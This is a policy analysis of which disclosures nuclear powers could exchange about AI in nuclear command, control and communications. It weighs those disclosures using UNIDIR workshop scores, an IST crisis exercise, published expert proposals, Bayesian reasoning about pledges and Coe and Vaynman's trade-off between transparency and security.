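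The first request should arguably be short. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention exchange forms about their biological work, but *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a UNIDIR study by Puscas, finds that they submit few forms and fill them in inconsistently. Some governments lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the bigger and more persistent problem. Others send wrong information by accident, because they run out of time or their agencies fail to coordinate, and these errors can create the suspicion that the exchange is meant to remove. Questions about nuclear AI would go to offices more secretive than those that handle the biological forms.

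### Eight things a government could disclose

The sentences in the table are invented. They show how specific a useful answer would be.

| Category | A sentence such a disclosure might contain |
|---|---|
| Human-control policy | "An officer confirms every attack warning before it reaches the head of government." |
| Definitions of terms | "In our documents, 'AI' means software that has learned from data. It excludes programs whose rules people wrote." |
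| List of NC3 functions | "We use machine learning to sort satellite images. We do not use it to assess attacks or transmit orders." |
| Testing and approval | "The deputy minister approves AI for warning centres after tests by an office that did not build it." |
| Incident definitions and contact points | "We will report any unordered approach by an autonomous vessel to within 20 kilometres of foreign forces. The duty officer's number is below." |
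| Notice of exercises | "From 3 to 9 May, up to 40 autonomous aircraft will fly in the area shown on the chart." |
| Budgets and programmes | "Next year's budget includes $60 million for machine learning in early warning." |
| Technical performance | "In tests, the warning model missed 2 of 1,000 simulated launches and raised 5 false alarms." |

Several governments have already published a human-control policy, so a new request should ask how the policy works. The questions can follow the minimum standard that Nikita Gryazin sets in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026): whether decision-makers know when AI has produced an assessment, whether they can challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and whether they have the authority and time to disregard it.

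An unofficial dialogue on AI and national security offers a working model for exchanging definitions. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run it since 2019. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American and Chinese teams saw a need for parallel glossaries, one from each side, so that each could understand what the other meant by a term. Governments could do the same without agreeing on a single definition. The OSCE states made a similar start on cyber terms in 2013, when they decided to share lists of national terminology voluntarily and leave a common glossary for later.

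In a list of functions, a government would state for each part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) whether it uses AI there. An American list could follow the five functions that US doctrine already names. The request would need careful wording because the doctrine, as Shanahan points out, distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. A request that mentioned only "command and control" could get a truthful answer that left out NC3's radars and satellites.

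Russia has already disclosed a little information of this kind. Su and colleagues cite a December 2024 interview in which General Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, said that replacing a human in a decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He also said that the AI his forces were introducing, even for some routine operations, had not yet been fully studied. Another government could ask which operations he meant, and what would have to change before replacing the human became practical.

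A state can describe how it tests and approves military AI without disclosing the results. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre note in *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021) that the United States already does this with legal reviews of weapons. It urges other countries to carry out strict reviews but does not share its own reviews of specific weapons.

An incident disclosure has to define the events a government will report and name someone who will answer questions about them. Officers on the planned US-China channel for "Super Intelligence" incidents, which Lonergan describes, will need to know what counts as such an incident. Naming the contact may be harder for Washington than for Beijing. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department has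 a formal AI portfolio, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI.

A named contact may also not answer the phone. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University quoted by AsiaOne, recalls that Chinese officials refused American calls about the February 2023 balloon incident. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. A good disclosure would therefore include what the contact may say without waiting for instructions and how soon a first reply should come.

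Giving notice of exercises would extend an established practice to autonomous systems. Horowitz and Scharre also propose that states share information before sending such systems into disputed areas. The budgets and programmes category covers spending lines and contracts. The technical performance category covers error rates, speed and the conditions in which a system fails.

### Four criteria for ranking them

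The most important criterion is how much an answer would reduce a dangerous misreading. A delegation can judge this by identifying the mistaken belief the answer would correct and considering what a government might do if it kept that belief. In the earlier example of powers A and B, a list of functions would have addressed B's fear about A's nuclear alert procedures, while a line in A's budget would not have.

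Another criterion is whether anyone outside the government can check the answer. Horowitz and Scharre observe that other states can watch how an autonomous ship or aircraft behaves even though they cannot see its code, so notice of exercises is fairly easy to check. A contact point is even easier to check, since the other side can call it. A statement that an officer confirms each warning is harder to check because it describes what happens inside a closed command post.

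The delegation should also ask what the answer would reveal to an attacker, because no government will disclose information that puts its command system at risk. A list of functions would show attackers which parts of the system depend on learned models, and they could try to mislead those models with corrupted data. Error rates would be riskier to disclose because they could show what a model tends to miss, while a glossary would give an attacker almost nothing.

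Finally, states' answers have to be comparable. AsiaOne reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that China and the United States could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Budgets are hard to compare because each government decides what counts as AI spending and how much of it to classify. Answers to fixed questions on a form are easier to compare than free-form essays.

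These criteria conflict most over software inside nuclear command. Facts about that software would correct the most dangerous mistakes, but outsiders could hardly check those facts, and attackers could use them.

It would be a mistake to score a state's willingness to answer alongside the other four criteria, because governments most readily accept requests they can answer without giving anything up, and those answers tend to contain little. Evidence of what governments would accept is still useful for seeing where a request is likely to fail.

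### What states told UNIDIR

In late May 2024, UNIDIR held a closed workshop on confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI for delegates from selected UN member states in every regional group. It gave them ten suggested measures, some with two ways of carrying them out, for a total of sixteen options. The delegates scored each option from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on "acceptability", meaning political acceptance and feasibility, and on "impact", meaning the expected positive effect. The table gives the average scores that Puscas reports.

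| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice on writing strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Raise awareness of AI misuse across disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Publish lessons from testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Promote unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
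| Hold military talks on uses of AI other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Fund training for legal reviewers of weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Strengthen domestic controls against proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Support civilian safety research at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Agree on high-risk uses and principles for them | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Hold expert exchanges on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish how legal reviews of weapons work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
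| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN group of governmental experts on CBMs | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates rated almost all the options favorably, with fourteen of the sixteen averaging at least 3 for acceptability. Because the respondents came from a single workshop, a gap of a tenth of a point between options means little. Puscas also cautions that the scores illustrate one consultation and do not represent all UN members.

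Agreeing on high-risk uses ranked first for impact but only eleventh for acceptability. Puscas calls it marginally less acceptable than impactful, but its impact score exceeded its acceptability score by more than any other option's did. She attributes the lower acceptability to the political commitment it would involve. Military talks covered similar risks without such a commitment and scored well on both scales.

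Delegates rated the acceptability of publishing lessons from testing at 3.5, but that of publishing how states conduct legal reviews at only 3.0. They also preferred funding the training of reviewers, at 3.3, to publishing review methods, and Puscas suggests that states may be less inclined to share information about their own processes. Publishing lessons from testing may have scored higher because a state can choose which lessons to include. If so, a disclosure baseline that asked for a state's actual approval procedure would be less acceptable than one that asked for lessons from testing.

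Exchanges on terminology scored 3.1, which is low for a measure that sounds harmless. In the discussion, some participants saw the lack of agreed terms as an obstacle to further measures. Others replied that states had developed CBMs for outer space without ever defining a space weapon.

The low scores for new institutions should not count against disclosure itself. Small delegations struggle to staff the existing meetings, and one view in the workshop was that states should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions".

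None of the sixteen options involved disclosing anything about nuclear command, and the survey covered AI in international security generally. The workshop also kept its participants' views anonymous, so the averages don't reveal how any nuclear-armed state voted. The scores are decent evidence that diplomats prefer talks and voluntary publication to commitments, but weak evidence about what China or the United States would reveal about a warning system.

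### What players in a simulated crisis wanted to know

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US research organisation, addressed the nuclear question more directly in a project for the State Department's arms control bureau. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's roundtables, two workshops and tabletop exercise. Participants included senior members of the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House science office, as well as leading AI researchers, including safety specialists. According to the paper, China and Russia had largely avoided discussing the subject.

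In the exercise, players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The designers added AI to the command system in stages. Players first decided whether to adopt it, then how to respond to a rival that was also adopting AI. In later rounds, the designers merged several data streams, fed them into a decision-support system, had an enemy attack that system, and finally added targeting tools.

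The players asked most about testing. They wanted accuracy figures, the sources of the data and some assurance that nobody had corrupted it. They also worried about how well the other side tested its systems, since a country in a hurry might skip checks. Helping a rival test better can make the software in its nuclear command more reliable, which lowers the risk of accidental war, but the players saw that sharing too much about methods may also improve the rival's forces. Some technical participants thought states could agree on open standards without revealing sensitive methods.

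Even people in the same room used the same words differently. Engineers used "explainability" to mean techniques built into a model to make its workings clearer, while policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. If Americans in neighbouring professions misunderstand each other on this point, two governments working through interpreters probably will too. This is a better reason to ask about definitions early than the UNIDIR scores are.

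One technical expert pointed out that a program raises different safety concerns when it suggests a possible attack for analysts to verify than when it is used to confirm that an attack is real. A government that disclosed only "AI in attack assessment: yes" would hide this difference. In addition to the list of functions, the form therefore needs a column for what people do with the output before anyone acts on it.

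Players trusted human advice more than machine advice, although several warned that people overestimate human intelligence reports as well. Most accepted a fictional program for reducing casualties but were much more divided over one that estimated the risk of escalation. Some were willing to leave systems they distrusted switched on during the crisis to measure how well they worked. Players also proposed telling the adversary that the systems were still in development. This might calm the adversary, who could not check the claim, but the claim would be misleading if officers were already looking at the output.

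Wehsener and colleagues also arranged possible CBMs on twelve scales, in four groups: limits on the use of AI, safety and responsible use, crisis communication, and education and knowledge sharing. Each scale runs from measures that need little effort and cooperation to those that need a great deal of both. The testing scale starts with an American official's statement that the United States will write standards for its nuclear systems and ends with a multilateral agreement on standards with inspections. The communication scale starts with an ambassador's WhatsApp message to a counterpart and ends with a hotline call between the American, Russian and Chinese presidents.

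The scales measure effort, not what the players supported. On these scales, most categories have a version that takes little effort, which a delegation can request before asking for the one that takes more.

The exercise is good evidence of what informed Americans would want to know in a crisis, but not of what Chinese or Russian officers would want to know or what either government would give in return. The AI researchers also shaped the results, and Wehsener and colleagues acknowledge that a group of decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different ones.

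### Four sets of proposals

Specialists have suggested many of the same measures for different reasons. Horowitz and Scharre set out a wide range of ideas early, in 2021, as subjects for research, without recommending any in particular. SIPRI published the report by Su and colleagues in 2025. In September 2026, two weeks before President Xi's visit to Washington, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang published an American and a Chinese view side by side in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Gryazin wrote for the European Leadership Network in July 2026, after a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts in Rome had called for a treaty on AI in nuclear command. His proposals are his own, since the network takes no institutional positions.

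| Source | Main danger | Measures relevant to a first request |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2021 | Untested or autonomous systems cause an accident | Openness about testing procedures; an agreement on autonomous incidents; human control of launch |
| Su and colleagues, 2025 | States endorse human control without saying what it covers | Human control defined for each nuclear function; testing standards; rules of behaviour |
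| Brookings, September 2026 | A cyberattack by an AI system looks like an order from the rival government | Red lines around nuclear command; a shared definition of human control; an incident hotline |
| European Leadership Network, July 2026 | Leaders lose the time they need to judge a warning | Exchange of human-control principles; notice of exercises; incident procedures |

Human control and incident handling appear in all four. Su and colleagues address incidents through rules for military encounters, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and a 1989 Soviet-American agreement on dangerous military activities. None of the four gives high priority to budgets or performance data.

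There is less agreement on human control than appears in the table. Horowitz and Scharre mean control over launching nuclear weapons, and they noted a drawback that later writers seldom mention. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want an automatic means of retaliation, and without one it might be quicker to fire on a doubtful warning. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or vital infrastructure. A delegation that asked for a "human-control policy" without specifying the action could receive an answer about either nuclear launches or cyberattacks.

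Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the authors have different kinds of accident in mind. Sisson and Jiang worry about a machine that attacks a network without orders, leaving the victim minutes to decide whether the rival government intended the attack. A phone line and a definition of an incident would help more in that case than a description of test procedures. Horowitz and Scharre worry that competition will push armed forces to field unreliable systems, so testing is a main concern of their paper. They would limit disclosure to general information about the testing process, because details could help an adversary build better weapons.

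Su and colleagues also want testing standards, but expect much of the practical work to happen inside governments or with their contractors because the systems are so sensitive. They and Gryazin favour fail-safe reviews, in which a government examines its own safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken nuclear use, and Gryazin wants states to repeat these reviews as the technology changes. A baseline could record when a review took place and which functions it covered, even if the findings stayed secret.

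The sharpest apparent conflict is over asking states to list the functions in which they use AI. Su and colleagues want clarity on how human oversight works across different nuclear functions, which states would find hard to provide without some account of where they use AI. Gryazin writes that the OSCE should not seek disclosure of sensitive nuclear systems. His objection seems to be mainly to sharing this information with the OSCE's 57 participating states, most of which have no nuclear weapons, since in the same article he asks the five NPT nuclear powers to discuss how they treat AI-generated assessments in warning systems.

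The audience also matters for human-control pledges. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons have objected in closed meetings that a principle of human control may legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. A UN questionnaire might face this objection, but talks between two nuclear powers would not.

None of these proposals is government policy. AsiaOne reported in September 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly endorsed Sisson and Jiang's ideas, though each government has since agreed to some form of two of them, the incident channel and the principle of human control.

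### A worked ranking with invented scores

A delegation can rank the categories by scoring each one from 1 to 5 on the four criteria and weighting the criteria. The scores below are invented to show the method. Higher is always better, so a 5 under "Secrecy" means that the answer would give an attacker almost no help.

| Category | Misreading | Checking | Comparison | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
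| Incident definitions and contacts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Notice of exercises | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| List of NC3 functions | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Definitions of terms | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Human-control policy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Testing and approval | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Budgets and programmes | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Technical performance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the delegation gives misreading 40 per cent of the weight and each of the other three criteria 20 per cent, the list of functions scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. If a more cautious ministry raises the weight on secrecy to 50 per cent and reduces the others in proportion, to 25 per cent for misreading and 12.5 per cent each for checking and comparison, the list's score falls to 3.0.

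| Category | Score with secrecy at 20% | Place | Score with secrecy at 50% | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions and contacts | 4.20 | 1 | 4.50 | 1 |
| Notice of exercises | 3.80 | 2 | 3.50 | 4 |
| List of NC3 functions | 3.60 | 3 | 3.00 | 5 |
| Definitions of terms | 3.40 | 4 | 4.00 | 2 |
| Human-control policy | 3.20 | 5 | 3.88 | 3 |
| Testing and approval | 2.80 | 6 | 2.88 | 6 |
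| Budgets and programmes | 2.00 | 7 | 2.75 | 7 |
| Technical performance | 1.60 | 8 | 1.38 | 8 |

Definitions and human-control policy each rise two places, because they consist of words a government can publish safely, while notice of exercises and the list of functions each fall two. A moderate weight on secrecy is enough to change the order. The list of functions falls behind definitions once secrecy has more than 25 per cent of the weight, and behind human-control policy at about 29 per cent.

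Incident definitions and contacts rank first under both weightings, and changing the other weights rarely alters that. If one criterion has a larger share and the other three split the rest equally, notice of exercises ranks first only when checking has more than half the weight. Definitions rank first only when comparison has more than half, and the list of functions only when misreading has more than 62.5 per cent.

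Changing a score can matter more than changing the weights. The list of functions scores 2 for secrecy on the assumption that it names the software or the sites. A list that gave only "yes" or "no" for each broad function might deserve a 4. Its total would then be 4.0 under both weightings, placing it second in the first ranking and tied for second with definitions in the other. Officials who disagree about asking for the list may be imagining different lists, so they should write out the form before arguing about its rank.

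A weighted sum also treats the categories as independent, which they are not. Definitions score only 2 for reducing misreading, but without them nobody can compare the lists of functions or the human-control policies. This is a reason to ask for definitions at the start, even under a weighting that ranks them fourth.

Incident definitions and contacts should therefore come first, together with a short glossary. The expert proposals also support starting with incidents, though Freeman doubts whether anyone will answer, which is a reason to test the contact early. Questions about how human control works can follow, since the answers reveal little and build on pledges governments have already made. Where forces meet regularly, as in the South China Sea, notice of exercises belongs in the same round, but a navy that wants to hide its movements will resist giving it.

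The list of functions is the most contested category, because it would correct the worst misreadings but is also where governments have the most to protect. Testing is contested because the players in the IST exercise wanted to know about it more than anything else. An official who shared their view could raise its invented score for misreading from 3 to 5, which would bring its total under the first weighting to 3.6, the same as the list of functions. Budgets and performance data can wait, because a compiler can collect published budgets without asking anyone, and no government is likely to give a rival the error rates of its warning system.

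## Weighing credibility against the security cost of disclosure

A government that describes its warning system to a rival may reveal something useful for an attack without convincing anyone. The details that would persuade a sceptic are often the ones an attacker would most like to have.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

In game theory, cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice and does not bind the speaker. It can still be informative when the speaker would gain nothing by lying. Two governments that exchange glossaries would gain nothing by lying, since neither benefits if the other misunderstands its terms. A promise of human control is different because a state wants its rival to stay calm whether or not it has let software take over attack assessment, and it can publish the same promise in either case. Kahn observes that nuclear powers would give up nothing by making such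 a pledge, which is also true of those that would be lying.

A costly signal is an action that is easier for an honest state to take than for a dishonest one. For example, a state could build a second warning centre where officers assess the sensor data without machine learning. It could not recover the construction money and would have to pay the officers every year. A state that secretly relied on automation would be paying for a centre it did not need.

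A state can also bind itself by arranging to suffer if it breaks its word. A statute does this because a government that ignored it would have to answer to legislators and perhaps judges. A president's promise beside a foreign leader is a weaker constraint because the penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. But a broken promise embarrasses a government only if somebody finds out, and perhaps only a few dozen people would know that a warning program no longer required an officer's input. Auditors, journalists and opposition politicians make discovery more likely, so breaking the same pledge is riskier in a country that has them.

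Reassurance is also harder to signal than resolve. A state loses little by committing to retaliation it already fully intends to carry out, but to calm a rival it usually has to give up something it would like to keep, even if it means no harm. For example, a government that adds a human check to its warning system accepts slower warnings, and the lost minutes could matter in a real attack.

### How far a statement should change a rival's mind

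A small calculation shows how much a pledge is worth as evidence. If exactly 100 of 200 hypothetical states kept humans in control of nuclear decisions, an analyst who knew nothing else about one of them would put the chance that it did so at 50 per cent.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the compliant states and 80 per cent of the others publish a pledge of human control. Of the 170 pledges, 90 come from compliant states, so an analyst who reads a pledge should raise the estimate to 90/170, or about 53 per cent. If 90 per cent of the compliant states also publish a detailed procedure, but only 30 per cent of the others do, then 90 of the 120 published procedures come from compliant states, and an analyst who reads one should raise the estimate to 75 per cent.

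The result depends on what the analyst believed beforehand and on the ratio between the two rates, which is 9 to 8 for the pledge and 3 to 1 for the procedure.

| Starting belief | After a pledge | After a detailed procedure | If no procedure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 43% | 3% |
| 50% | 53% | 75% | 13% |
| 80% | 82% | 92% | 36% |

In the last column, silence counts heavily against a state only because the example assumes that nearly all compliant states publish their procedures. Most governments keep them secret. If 30 per cent of compliant states and 10 per cent of non-compliant states published a procedure, publication would still raise the probability that a state is compliant from 50 to 75 per cent, while silence would lower it only to 44 per cent.

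Nobody has measured any of these rates. The 30 per cent figure is based on the assumption that a detailed lie is hard to sustain because it has to agree with training manuals, exercises, budgets and testimony. That is plausible for the United States, but less so for a state that publishes little else that could contradict the lie. If 60 per cent of non-compliant states would publish a false procedure, reading a published procedure should raise the estimated probability that a state complies only from 50 to 60 per cent. The share of non-compliant states that publish false procedures could also rise over time if governments learned that such documents earn goodwill.

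The calculation also sorts states into two types, although a real government might require officers to confirm every warning while letting software rank strike options unsupervised. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation for each function.

### How adversaries have read no-first-use pledges

The closest historical evidence concerns promises never to use nuclear weapons first. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Narang and Michelini, 2024) examines how adversaries perceived such pledges by the Soviet Union, China and India. An abstract of the draft, published by the University of Oslo, dates the Soviet case from 1977 to 1991, the Chinese from 1964 and the Indian from 1999.

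Using the theory of costly signals, they predicted that a rival would judge the risk of first use by political and military conditions, whether or not a pledge existed. The evidence suggested that adversaries believe a pledge only if relations are already fairly good or if the state's armed forces cannot strike them first. Usually, relations are hostile and the state has at least a latent ability to strike first, so its rivals keep planning for a first strike. The draft adds that where a pledge would be believed, it is almost unnecessary. The table above shows a similarly small effect, with a pledge moving a suspicious analyst from 20 to 22 per cent and a trusting one from 80 to 82.

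Alberque (2025) is similarly suspicious of China's proposal for a no-first-use treaty among the five NPT nuclear powers. He grants that it sounds reasonable at first glance, but objects that it excludes nuclear-armed states outside the NPT and neglects the purpose of deterrence, which is to prevent attacks of any kind.

Three countries are a small sample, and hostility and first-strike ability often occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. It is also hard to establish what leaders privately believed about a rival's promise while the rivalry continues, as it does in the Chinese and Indian cases. A pledge can also have uses besides persuading an adversary. *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that adopting the policy would significantly reduce the risk of nuclear war through miscalculation or accident. Some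 of that benefit would not depend on anyone's trust if the United States changed its war plans and alert levels to match. But it would then come mostly from the changed forces, which is close to what Talmadge and her colleagues conclude.

Pledges about AI look less credible than no-first-use pledges on the military condition. A country without long-range missiles cannot strike a distant rival first, but any nuclear power that employs programmers has a latent ability to automate its command system. AI pledges look more credible on motive, because a leader who is losing a war might want to use nuclear weapons first, but few leaders would want a machine to take that decision away from them. Rivals probably already believe that humans will decide on a launch, for reasons that have little to do with the pledges. They have less reason to assume that humans will check every warning, because the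 need for speed is a reason to use software for that task.

No published survey experiment appears to have tested how foreign officials or voters react to a pledge of human control. The nearest experiments tested the reverse, whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible. Researchers presented British members of parliament and two samples of the British public with a scenario about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, and found some but inconsistent evidence that it does. The respondents were reacting to a hypothetical threat, so the results are little guide to how Chinese or American planners would read a promise. They suggest, however, that a government could gain bargaining power by leaving human control in doubt. If so, a government that makes a clear pledge gives up that power, which is a reason for a rival to take the pledge a little more seriously.

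### Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare

A state could make a bare pledge more persuasive by letting its rival see more. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do this because inspectors who can see whether a base holds banned weapons can also see how to attack it. In their view, fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain the shortage of agreements, because a state could always prove its compliance by allowing enough inspection.

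Their model has two states. One might arm in secret, and the other watches it and may respond with war or an arms build-up of its own. They could instead agree that the first state will not arm, in return for better treatment. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future periods, the first state keeps its word if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding arms and war, which the cheater stands to lose. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

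With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, the temptation is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 and the penalty is 1 + 9τ, so the agreement holds if τ is at least one third. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a security requirement, a maximum level of openness beyond which the watching state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If that maximum were a half, the agreement could work with any τ between a third and a half, but if it were a quarter, no agreement could work.

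A surprising consequence is that the two states could always reach an agreement if openness revealed nothing militarily useful. However tempting it was to cheat, they could keep adding inspectors until cheating had no chance of success.

Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from Iraq, the years between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both guarded him and concealed the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Most senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. In terms of the earlier calculation,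 they overestimated how often a compliant state would admit inspectors, so they treated the obstruction as stronger evidence than it was.

In the interwar years, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on British help against Germany if it saw the shortage.

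The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that their own government could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had been protecting themselves from embarrassment more than protecting the country.

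Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming over the past two centuries. That figure shows how much their cases matter, but not that the trade-off caused all of that spending. An older school of research regarded domestic politics as the main obstacle to agreement, but Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block an agreement only because the trade-off rules out inspections strict enough to satisfy them. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree. The INF case fits that argument too, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of talks.

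### Applying the trade-off to a list of AI functions

The trade-off applies to a list of the places where a state uses AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), even though the model is about limits on weapons and such a list limits nothing. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness and warn that a reader may infer things the reporting state did not mean to reveal. In their account, openness is more dangerous when the activity is small and hard to tell from civilian work, so that outsiders need to look closely, and when other secrets are kept in the same place, and both conditions hold for AI in nuclear command.

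The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that AI could give an adversary new ways to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command. The table covers this risk and the risk of corrupted data for four functions.

| Function | Fear that an honest answer could correct | What a "yes" might tell an attacker | Secrets kept in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
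| Searching satellite images | Quick reactions mean a nuclear alert | Decoys that fool image software may work | What the satellites can see |
| Attack assessment | Software can start a response by itself | False sensor data could mislead commanders | Sensor coverage and alert thresholds |
| Strike planning | The state is preparing to strike at short notice | Little of immediate use | Targets and war plans |
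| Transmitting orders | A launch order could go out without a leader | Which network software to attack | Codes and backup routes |

Answering "no" when asked whether it uses AI for a function puts a state's security at much less risk than answering "yes". An attacker learns only that there is no model to corrupt, and the worst the answer can expose is backwardness, as with the British cupboard. A state might therefore prefer to publish only the functions for which it does not use AI. But a rival who sees "no" beside three functions and nothing beside the fourth will infer that the state uses AI for the fourth. Two governments can reduce this risk by agreeing on the form before either fills it in, and by leaving out any function that one of them could not answer for truthfully.

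An accurate list can also alarm the state that receives it. Shanahan writes that AI able to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. A government that disclosed such a program to show that humans supervise it would confirm to its rival a threat worse than the rival had suspected. The program is not part of NC3, so a form restricted to command functions would not cover it, and a government should think carefully before volunteering it.

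### Canfil's opacity trap

Disclosure carries a risk of imitation as well as attack. *The Opacity Trap*, a 2026 article by Justin Key Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, examines why states wait to govern new technologies. *Controlling Tomorrow*, his working paper on the same question (Canfil 2019, revised May 2026), gives the reasoning.

A state that leads in a technology keeps it secret so that others cannot copy it. Its rivals keep their work secret too, so the leader cannot tell how close behind they are. Believing its lead is long, it sees no reason to negotiate limits. By the time it discovers the competition, the technology is already emerging or in service, and the leader is in a race it cannot win. Early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted leader who suspects its advantage will be short-lived.

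Canfil formalises this in a model where states learn about each other's progress over time. He tests it on two little-known Cold War cases, weather-altering weapons and deep-sea missile launch systems, and on his own data on anticipatory agreements since 1850. States eventually banned nuclear weapons on the seabed in a 1971 treaty and hostile modification of the environment in a 1977 convention, so early limits are possible.

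An earlier version of the project, described in a seminar announcement from Harvard's Belfer Center, had a different explanation, in which rival groups of advisers, each with its own bureaucratic interests, give leaders conflicting forecasts about a technology. That version also included the claim that anticipatory bans are far more common than even supporters of arms control had suggested. Both explanations may be partly right, but the change is a reason to be cautious about treating secrecy as the only cause of delay.

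By this argument, a government that leads in military AI has a selfish reason to exchange information. If it described some of its own uses in return for a similar account from a rival, it would learn how large its lead is. The rival has less to gain, since an honest answer would reveal how far behind it is, or how close. The information also has to be worth the risk of imitation. Stating who confirms a warning gives a rival's engineers nothing to copy, but disclosing the design of the warning model might save them years of work.

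Perry World House argues that it is not too late to act early on AI, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement made now would cover capabilities that will keep changing for years. Slow adoption seems especially likely in nuclear command, where the United States was still replacing floppy disks in 2019.

### The case for deliberate ambiguity

Governments also stay vague on purpose. A state that fears a first strike is safer if its enemy cannot be sure of destroying its command system. Published details about that system make such an attack easier to plan. Vague language also leaves governments room to change course while a technology is immature.

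China has long made a version of this argument about nuclear weapons. At NPT meetings, it argues that transparency must not reduce any state's security, that the countries with the largest arsenals should go first, and that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers. Chinese specialists add that a small force survives partly because outsiders don't know its exact size or location. In their view, if a stronger and a weaker power disclose equally, the stronger one benefits because it has the satellites and accurate missiles to exploit what it learns.

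Coe and Vaynman's model supports the last point, because in it the harm from openness depends on what the other side can do with the information. China's argument has weakened as its arsenal has grown, but it still applies to a command system that the United States might be able to disable. American officials had the opposite complaint during the Cold War. They believed that their country's general openness put it at a disadvantage, because Soviet analysts could learn so much from public sources. For AI, that openness gives Washington a reason to disclose first. Congress, auditors and the press have already published a good deal about American command systems, so one more document would add little to what China knows.

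Some Americans oppose AI arms control altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. They object to limits on AI, which a disclosure baseline does not impose, but someone who shares their view might reasonably see disclosure as a step towards such limits.

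The main argument against ambiguity is that rivals will guess at whatever a state does not disclose. Su and colleagues warn in a SIPRI study that fear of falling behind may push a state to put more AI into its own nuclear systems, so a secretive state can provoke the competition it hoped to avoid. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how ambiguous nuclear language leads some observers to treat every gesture as a threat, so that they spread fear and eventually stop paying attention, and others to dismiss a real threat as a bluff, which leaves them exposed.

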